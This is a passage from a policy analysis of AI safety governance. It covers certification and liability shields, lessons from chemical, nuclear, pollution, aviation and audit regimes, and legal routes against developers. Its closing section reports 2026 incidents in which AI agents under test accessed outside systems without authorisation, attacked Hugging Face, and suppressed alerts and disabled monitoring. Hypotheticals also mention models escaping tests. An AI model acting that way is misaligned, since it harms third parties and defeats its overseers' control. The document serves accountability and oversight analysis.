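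The commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a certifier that several major developers used, since revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and intends it only for serious misconduct. A commission that could fine certifiers or restrict new certificates could respond earlier to smaller failures, and its threats might be more credible. The commission would also need staff who could recognise a weak audit, so the government would still have to pay for expertise under private certification.

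Some victims would lose a remedy under Ball's scheme. Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to empty a woman's savings account, after the developer carelessly failed to fix a known weakness. Without the scheme's protection for developers, she could try to sue the developer for negligence. With it, her tort claim against the developer would fail unless its carelessness amounted to gross negligence or recklessness. She could still sue the fraudster, but he might be impossible to find or have no money left.

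Ball replies that the protection has limits. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a model that escaped during testing and defrauded strangers, and it would leave consumer protection and civil rights statutes in place. He also regards litigation as an inefficient way to compensate people. He estimates that only about half of the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Certification is meant to prevent the harm.

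The vaccine comparison counts against Ball's scheme as much as for it. The vaccine programme gives injured people another source of compensation, but Ball's outline includes no fund for victims of AI misuse. Prevention is preferable to compensation, but it will sometimes fail, and victims would then bear more of their losses themselves.

Ball allows for a weaker version in which developers would have full protection only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. For larger claims, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim provided evidence to the contrary. Applying this presumption to every claim would let people with smaller losses go to court too, although Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join. To overturn the presumption, victims would need evidence about the developer's precautions, and most of it would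 be in confidential audit reports. The protection would be fairer if developers that relied on a certificate in court had to disclose the audit behind it.

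## How have mixed safety regimes worked in other industries?

Other dangerous industries have combined company rules, private inspectors and public regulators for decades, and researchers and official inquiries have studied the results. The five cases here come from chemicals, nuclear power, pollution control, aviation and finance. They differ mainly in who could punish a careless company and who paid the people checking it.

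### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at careless companies also hurt careful ones. The main US trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded in 1989 by adopting Responsible Care and making it a condition of membership.

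The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment, which no outsider had to verify. In the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

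*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether such a programme could work. It used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report to the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. The study weighted each chemical by its toxicity and estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit. Facilities that emitted more than estimated counted as poor performers.

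Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same line of business. After the programme began, they improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully report large cuts while doing no better than non-members.

King and Lenox suggest that membership acted as a "smoke screen". Outsiders could not easily tell a company that had changed its practices from one that had only signed up, so poor performers gained respectability with little effort. Campaigners may also have shifted their attention to non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990. The evidence that the programme failed to help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm, because the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant once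 King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Their study measured routine emissions rather than accidents, which were the public's main fear after Bhopal.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, a US inquiry that reported in 2011, viewed Responsible Care more favourably. It credited executives of leading firms with pressing laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. But the association was already relying on peer pressure during the years that King and Lenox studied, and members still did not outperform other companies. The industry later introduced a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its reply to the research, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

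King and Lenox could discover how poorly Responsible Care worked in the 1990s only because federal law made chemical plants report the same figures every year. Frontier developers publish no comparable figures on, say, how often their safeguards fail, so if an AI safety programme worked as poorly, outsiders might not find out for years.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards and also told the industry to set and police its own. By December the nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

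The Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. It found that a team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third of the team were permanent inspectors and the rest were on loan from the industry. Some of those on loan joined for a single inspection, and they could not come from the utility being inspected. The team spent two weeks at the site and several more analysing data and writing its report.

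Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in private and told them every site's grade. The grades, which the public never learned, ran from 1 (the best) to 5. Between 10% and 15% of sites received a 3 or a 4. An executive whose site received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s.

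INPO also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government regulator that can order a plant to close. INPO told the NRC about serious problems at particular sites. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to give the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of these cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers therefore risked losing the plant's income.

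Insurers added to the pressure by carrying out their own inspections. The blogger Devanney claims that a US plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He also argues that federal liability law made operators one another's insurers, because all of them must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. His claim about getting insurance is plausible, but he is a partisan of INPO who dismisses the NRC's inspectors as inept.

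Most observers consider INPO a success. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who concluded in a 1994 book that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, reports two decades of better performance and credits the utilities, the NRC and INPO together. This evidence is weaker in one respect than the evidence on Responsible Care. INPO inspected every site, so researchers had no uninspected plants for comparison and cannot easily separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

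The main difference from AI is competition. Rees noted that government regulation limited competition between utilities, so one operator could lend engineers to inspect another without revealing much of commercial value. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn training methods that would be very valuable to OpenAI. AI developers could probably copy INPO's private grades more easily than its use of rivals' staff as inspectors.

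### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike INPO, which answered to the industry as a whole, many auditors answer to the company they examine. In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began requiring heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors could lose their certification for filing a false report and an audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

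In practice, plants could shop for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose about half of them for a package of four changes in 2009 and 2010:

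- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees;
- independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, which the researchers called back-checks;
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

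Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and almost all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

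The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold. Honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave mild offenders very little reason to do so.

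Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, and they suspect that some would fail alone. A higher fee without back-checks, for instance, might only have raised the auditors' income. The experiment also lasted just two years, and the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors. Gujarat's government was still convinced, and in 2015 it introduced statewide software that assigns auditors at random, so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant.

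In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same pipe, usually within a couple of weeks, repeat the measurement, and compare it with a numerical limit. Testers can rerun some AI evaluations in the same way, but they have no agreed limit for most dangerous capabilities. It is also much harder to recheck a judgement about whether a model would deceive its developer than to recheck a water sample.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

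Aviation regulators go further and delegate some of their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain employees of aircraft manufacturers to confirm on its behalf that parts of a design meet its rules. The Deepwater Horizon commission explained that such arrangements are attractive because few people have the necessary expertise and the government often cannot match the salaries that companies offer them. Boeing continued to pay its authorised employees while they acted for the FAA.

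The Boeing 737 MAX had a new flight-control function, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, but some FAA specialists who needed to know about the change did not. Faulty readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again for 20 months.

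In a 2020 report, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives criticised the FAA's oversight of Boeing and found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had failed to pass on important information. It also described the commercial pressure on Boeing to compete with Airbus. Congress then gave the FAA a direct role in approving the company employees who act for it.

The FAA had relied on delegation for decades before the MAX, and air travel became much safer during that time, so two crashes do not prove that delegation can never work. But a regulator that delegates the detailed work may lose the knowledge it needs to ask the right questions. The FAA could have demanded more information about MCAS at any time if it had understood how much the function had changed.

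An aviation regulator can ground an aircraft, and airlines will stop flying it. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to switch off a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. But if the developer had published the model's weights, people would already have copies, and no order to the developer could recall them all.

### Financial auditors after Enron

Until 2002, American accounting firms largely regulated themselves by reviewing one another's work. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following July.

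The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit supervised by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Duflo and colleagues note that the board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and required a committee of each company's directors, instead of its managers, to hire the auditor.

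Sarbanes-Oxley gave auditors a reason to fear the overseer, but the audited company still pays them, so they still have a reason to please it. Three former SEC chairmen told Congress that companies should have to change their auditors periodically, but legislators left this requirement out of the Act. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no reform in any country that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

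The overseer's effect is difficult to isolate. The Act covered public companies across the country, so nobody could run a comparison like the one in Gujarat. It also changed several other rules at once, for example by requiring chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally. Sarbanes-Oxley is therefore better evidence that a country can build a public overseer for a private profession than of how much the overseer improves audits.

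Shareholders also have a reason to want accurate financial audits, since they lose money when accounts are false, and the directors who hire the auditor are supposed to represent them. Many of the people whom a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer. A board committee like the one in the White House Accord has less reason to act for them, especially if a safety measure would reduce profits.

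### Which conditions matter, and does AI meet them?

Four conditions recur in these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each regime met them, with frontier AI in the last row.

| Regime | Credible public sanction | Checkers' pay independent of the firm | Firms suffer from one another's accidents | Regulator understands the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | None in the programme | No outside checkers | Yes, through reputation | No regulator in the programme |
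| INPO | Yes | Largely, because the whole industry funds it | Yes | Yes |
| Gujarat experiment | Yes, for the worst polluters | Yes | Not a factor | Yes, once readings were reliable |
| 737 MAX certification | Yes, but the FAA acted after the crashes | No | Weakly | Not well enough |
| Auditing after Sarbanes-Oxley | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Frontier AI | In the EU; weak in the US | Rarely | Disputed | Disputed |

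Responsible Care and INPO both relied on peer pressure, but only INPO had a credible public sanction behind it, because it could call on a regulator with the power to close a plant. The Deepwater Horizon commission gives another warning from the American electricity industry, where power companies that opposed regulation of toxic coal ash adopted a voluntary plan instead, and the federal environmental agency held off regulating. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

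The European Commission can threaten frontier developers with serious penalties, but American states cannot. A US nuclear operator needs the regulator's approval to build and run a reactor (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *The United States of America Tenth National Report*), but no American law requires an AI developer to get a licence before it trains or releases a model.

Developers usually choose the people who check them. Even under Illinois's compulsory audits, each developer will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A state could instead assign auditors from an approved list, pay them from a levy on large developers, and ask a state testing institute to repeat one in five of the auditors' tests.

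Random assignment would be harder for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth. New evaluators would also need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients, which would mean repeating this learning less often but would give auditor and client more time to grow close. The central pool and the back-checks would be easier to copy.

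Jennifer Nash studied trade associations' environmental codes and found them only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. AI developers may be in a similar position, since a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. But a developer might also win customers from a rival that had an accident, and unlike nuclear operators, developers are not legally required to pay for one another's damage.

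Even a strong common interest may not lead companies to reduce danger. King and Lenox point out that chemical companies shared an interest in protecting their industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by changing public opinion without making the industry safer. If every large AI developer had to pay into a fund after a serious accident, they would share a direct financial interest in preventing accidents. They would also have a reason to inspect one another, as long as they could agree on how to protect their secrets.

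*Regulators need to understand the work.* Optimists can point to the British and American testing institutes, whose staff have found flaws that developers missed. Sceptics can reply that companies pay far more than governments and that models change quickly, so officials may end up depending on developers as the FAA depended on Boeing. King and Lenox conclude that industry schemes may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", who know enough to spot a failure and are independent enough to punish it. In frontier AI, these qualities are mostly split between bodies, with expertise in the testing institutes and legal powers in the EU's AI Office.

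## What can general law enforce without an AI statute?

The American states' AI laws carry small penalties, but developers also face older laws that apply to every business. A company that deceives customers, carelessly injures people or misleads investors can be taken to court even if no statute mentions AI. These laws can also give a company's voluntary statements legal force, usually indirectly. A court will rarely order a company to do what it promised in a blog post, but it may penalise the company for misleading people, or treat the promise as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

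### False safety claims

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show three things:

- the company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead;
- it was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances;
- the point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or did.

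The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. Suppose a developer advertises that an outside laboratory attacks every model's safeguards before release, but the developer releases its newest model without that test. The claim is false, and it would probably matter to a bank choosing a model. If the missing test concerned biological weapons, the developer could argue that people who use a chatbot to write emails do not choose it based on such tests. But the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material, so the developer would have to rebut that presumption.

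Only the FTC can sue under section 5. It usually begins with an order to stop the practice and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012, after the FTC accused it of deceiving users about privacy, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A practice is fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not intend to deceive. Public prosecutors can seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted one violation for each of 200,000 subscribers who saw a false claim, the maximum would be $500 million, far above the $1 million per violation in California's AI law, though the court could choose a much lower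 figure. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can win an injunction or their money back but not damages.

Vague promises often fall outside both laws. "We take safety seriously" is what lawyers call puffery, a claim too general for a reasonable person to rely on. A promise about the future is generally deceptive only if the company did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. Anthropic's withdrawal of its earlier, stricter commitment to pause was therefore not deceptive in itself. Describing its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" gives the company further protection.

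The difference between a legal duty and a promise matters for OpenAI, which now has two frameworks. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, the company published a narrower Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework provides for third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, but in the new one the company says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". If OpenAI skipped outside testing, California would find it hard to prove a breach of the new framework and would probably have to argue that the older one had misled people.

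OpenAI also promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but the text had not changed in 17 months. Even this fairly specific promise is hard to enforce, because OpenAI might have reviewed the document and decided not to change it.

### Negligence

Negligence law lets injured people sue for damages. A claimant must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them harm. For example, patients might bring a claim if they were harmed because a model broke out of a badly isolated test and disabled a hospital's computers.

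1. *Duty.* The developer had to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm to others.
2. *Breach.* It took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken.
3. *Causation.* The hospital's computers would have kept working if the developer had been careful, and the harm was a foreseeable result of the carelessness.
4. *Damage.* The hospital suffered a loss that the law recognises. Many courts reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, which are common in cyberattacks.

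Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. If better monitoring would have cost $3 million and reduced the chance of a $400 million loss by two percentage points, it would have prevented $8 million of expected harm. A developer that refused to pay for it would have trouble arguing that its decision was reasonable.

A published framework can be evidence for either side. If the developer had promised continuous monitoring and then switched it off, the hospital could cite the promise to show that the developer knew about the danger and had a practical precaution available. A developer that followed its framework could offer its compliance as evidence of care. Neither kind of evidence is conclusive, since a company can promise more than the law requires or write a policy that is too weak.

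Similarly, courts can find a company negligent even if it meets industry standards. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these two tugs responsible. Reasonable care can therefore require more than any leading AI developer currently does, although a claimant would need experts to explain what the industry should have done.

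### The limits of suing after a catastrophe

Causation would be hard to prove if someone used a model to make a weapon. In the earlier example of a company's test for biological-weapon risk, 31% of volunteers succeeded with the model and 18% without it. Of every 31 successes with the model, about 18 would have happened anyway and 13, or 42%, depended on it. In a civil court, a victim must show that the model more likely than not made the difference, so a victim with only these figures would lose, even though the company should have held the release under its own rule. The model would have to more than double the success rate for a victim to win on the figures alone. The attacker's conversations with the model might be better evidence, if the developer had kept them.

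A developer could also argue that the attacker's crime, not its own carelessness, legally caused the harm. That argument is harder to make if the developer's framework named this misuse as a danger. Ball's certification scheme would remove many such claims against developers.

Even a successful claimant cannot collect more than the company has. Suppose a $1 billion precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of $5 trillion of damage. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, five times its cost. But if the company could pay at most $500 billion before going bankrupt, its own expected saving would be only $500 million, so a company that cared only about its own finances would skip the precaution.

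The largest problem is timing, because a negligence claim for damages requires an injury. A developer that narrowly avoids a disaster therefore owes nothing. Liability may deter carelessness beforehand, but a court would assess the developer's precautions only after they had failed.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. A factory that pollutes a town's air is a typical example. Officials can ask a court to end the nuisance without waiting for every threatened injury to occur. They still have to show that the danger is real, and courts are reluctant to stop a business because of a speculative harm.

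The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI combines public nuisance and unfair competition claims. Four nonprofits combined the same claims when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on 12 November 2026, asking a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the nonprofits rely on past incidents and the potential for future harm.

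The nonprofits face more obstacles than a state would. In California, a private party can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury of its own, and under the unfair competition law only if it lost money or property. The nonprofits also want a court to halt the work of five companies indefinitely, which is a very broad order. A judge might more readily require a company to isolate its tests properly.

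Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. California courts made former paint manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim against an opioid manufacturer and warned against using the doctrine to regulate products. An AI model that attacks outside computers during a test is more like a traditional nuisance than a legal product is, because the developer still controls the source of the harm.

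### OpenAI's undertakings to two states

An attorney general can also obtain safety promises by negotiating. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. To restructure its for-profit business in 2025, it had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because both supervise charities. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but under pressure from the two offices it kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

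The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these main safety undertakings:

- On safety and security, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider investors' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
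- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's, and receives all the safety information that the corporation's directors receive.
- Senior managers are available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of another nonprofit committee every six months.

The attorney general and the nonprofit are the parties to the memorandum, and either can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court. Neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot rewrite these promises on its own, as it can its frameworks. Customers and the public have no stated right to enforce them. The agreement does not set a fine, so the attorney general would have to ask the court for an order or another remedy.

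OpenAI's commitments to Delaware are largely the same, but Delaware made them conditions for not objecting to the restructuring. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". That role gives her grounds to go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments.

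The undertakings specify who decides and what they may consider, but not how safe a model must be. California would have a strong case if the corporation released a model that the committee had halted. It would have a much harder case if the committee approved a dangerous model, because the state would have to show that the decision-makers had improperly considered profits or breached some other duty. The nonprofit's board can also give up the special shares through which it controls the corporation. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the agreement does not give the attorney general a veto.

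Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff, and without staff, a part-time committee would depend on OpenAI for most of its information. OpenAI has also not published the contract that defines the committee's approval right.

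The nonprofit's board also overlaps with the company's. About six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI added Paul Christiano as a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. That made two such directors out of 11, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. The other nine must put the mission first on safety decisions while also overseeing a business that needs investors.

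### Government contracts and insurance

A government buyer can turn a safety promise into a contractual duty. It could require a developer to report incidents within 48 hours, give an evaluator access and maintain specified safeguards. If the developer broke these terms, the agency could cancel the contract or claim damages. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A developer that falsely certified a required test and caused a $40 million loss could owe $120 million before penalties. Employees who know about such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

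These duties apply only to what the contract covers. An agency that buys one version of a model may have no say over an unreleased model in the developer's laboratory. It can also waive a safety term, or ask for fewer safeguards because it wants a more useful product.

Insurers can impose conditions too, such as outside testing or prompt notice of incidents, and refuse to pay if the developer ignores them. But they can also exclude AI from a policy, and since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding claims related to generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves victims more dependent on the developer's own money and removes the insurer's reason to inspect the developer.

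Insurance may not be available for the largest risks. Anthropic told investors that it might be unable to insure against a "catastrophic AI-related incident" because the damages could be so large, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Insurance is therefore more likely to improve precautions against moderate losses than against the catastrophes that frontier safety policies mainly address.

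### Selling shares to the public

When a company offers shares to the public in the United States, it must file a registration statement describing its business and risks. If the statement contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission, buyers can sue. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and the banks that sell the shares (underwriters) can avoid liability by showing that they investigated properly. For statements made elsewhere, such as in an interview, investors must generally prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their loss.

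Anthropic has completed its offering, selling about 980 million shares at $83 each. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. Trading began on 19 November. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June, but that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI plans to wait until 2027. OpenAI does not face the stricter liability for errors in a registration statement until it sells shares under one, though ordinary securities fraud law already covers its private share sales.

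Investors' damages could be much larger than the penalties in any state AI law. If Anthropic's filing had falsely described a safeguard and the shares fell to $60 when the truth emerged, buyers at the offer price would have lost $23 a share. If the falsehood caused the whole fall and all 980 million shares qualified, the damages would be about $22.5 billion. The money would go to investors, not to anyone the model had harmed.

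Securities law also penalises misstatements about a danger rather than the danger itself. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that it also said it could not guarantee its safeguards would be adequate. An investor who loses money after such a disaster will find it harder to claim that Anthropic concealed the risk. A warning gives a company less protection if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility.

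On the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace the training and release of models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company's IPO filing appears more cautious. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* interprets it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and thinks most measures for pacing AI development must apply to the whole industry. Investors could point to the difference between the promise and the filing, but the promise would be hard to disprove in court because the company decides when it has enough confidence.

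Disclosure has already produced useful evidence, including Anthropic's statement in November that it had met its automated-research threshold. Shareholders can do little with such information except sell their shares or sue. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

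### Who can sue, and when?

| Route | Who can sue | Must harm come first? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | No | Order to stop; penalties for breaking it |
| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors; people who lost money or property | Only for private claimants | Injunction, restitution; penalties in public suits |
| Negligence | Injured people | Yes | Damages |
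| Public nuisance | Public officials; specially injured people | Not always | Order to end the nuisance |
| OpenAI's undertakings | Attorneys general | No | Court order |
| Government contract | The agency | No | Cancellation or damages |
| Securities law | Investors; SEC | Investors need a loss | Damages; SEC penalties |

On the accountability test, general law usually makes clear who owes the duty, since it applies to the company that made the claim or caused the harm. Specific claims are easy to check, but whether a company took "reasonable" care is open to dispute. Except for disclosures required by securities law, evidence may stay inside the company until a lawsuit or investigation compels its release. Courts can judge the conduct and impose serious consequences. Much of general law is therefore fully enforceable, though often only after a long case.

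### Does liability discourage honesty?

In their suit, the nonprofits cite past warnings by the companies' own executives, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. In one, Amodei suggested in 2025 that there was a 25% chance AI development would end disastrously. A cautious lawyer might conclude that executives should stop talking about danger and that frameworks should promise as little as possible.

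Saying less can also create legal risk. A company selling shares can be sued for omitting a material risk, and California and the EU require the largest developers to document how they manage severe risks. The incentive to say less is strongest for voluntary statements that go beyond these requirements, such as a detailed account of a failed test.

In American law, if a company repairs a dangerous product after an accident, claimants generally cannot use the repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Legislators could give candid reports of failed tests similar protection. They would have to limit this protection carefully, because a report that a safeguard failed may also be the best proof that the developer knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

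## What consequences followed the 2026 incidents at AI developers?

In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accessed external computer systems without authorisation. An agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with little human direction. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that about 700 agents allegedly took part over roughly two and a half days.

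The companies responded before the authorities did. California filed the first state lawsuit over the attacks 118 days after OpenAI disclosed what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| April | Incident | Earliest of the Anthropic test breaches that the company later disclosed |
| June | Incident | OpenAI models access non-public data on Australian government websites, according to California |
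| July | Incident | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July | Discovery | Hugging Face tells OpenAI about the attack |
| 21 July | Disclosure | OpenAI announces the attack |
| 30 July | Disclosure | Anthropic announces that its models breached three organisations |
| 18 August | Company action | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training |
| 24 August | Official action | The EU's AI Office sends its first requests for information |
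| By 6 September | Official action | California opens a formal investigation |
| 16 September | Company action | OpenAI publishes a framework for disclosing incidents |
| End of September | Official action | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| By 14 October | Official action | The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 16 November | Official action | California sues OpenAI |

### Disclosure, outside reports and pauses

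OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his complaint that the company had ignored or missed signs of trouble for weeks. If he is right, Hugging Face detected a problem that OpenAI's own monitoring should have caught. Victims' reports are a poor substitute for monitoring because some victims never notice a break-in.

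Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers often disclosed other incidents weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. In its September framework, OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promise is broader than the reporting duty in SB 53, California's AI law, but it is voluntary, and OpenAI decides what it covers.

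There is some evidence that OpenAI became more open. In early October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company trying only to protect its reputation would probably not have disclosed this. Bonta then cited the report in his lawsuit, which may discourage similar disclosures.

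OpenAI also gave outsiders enough information to investigate the July attack. METR and Redwood Research published their findings on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. Without outside reports, the public would have had only accounts from the attacker's developer and the victim.

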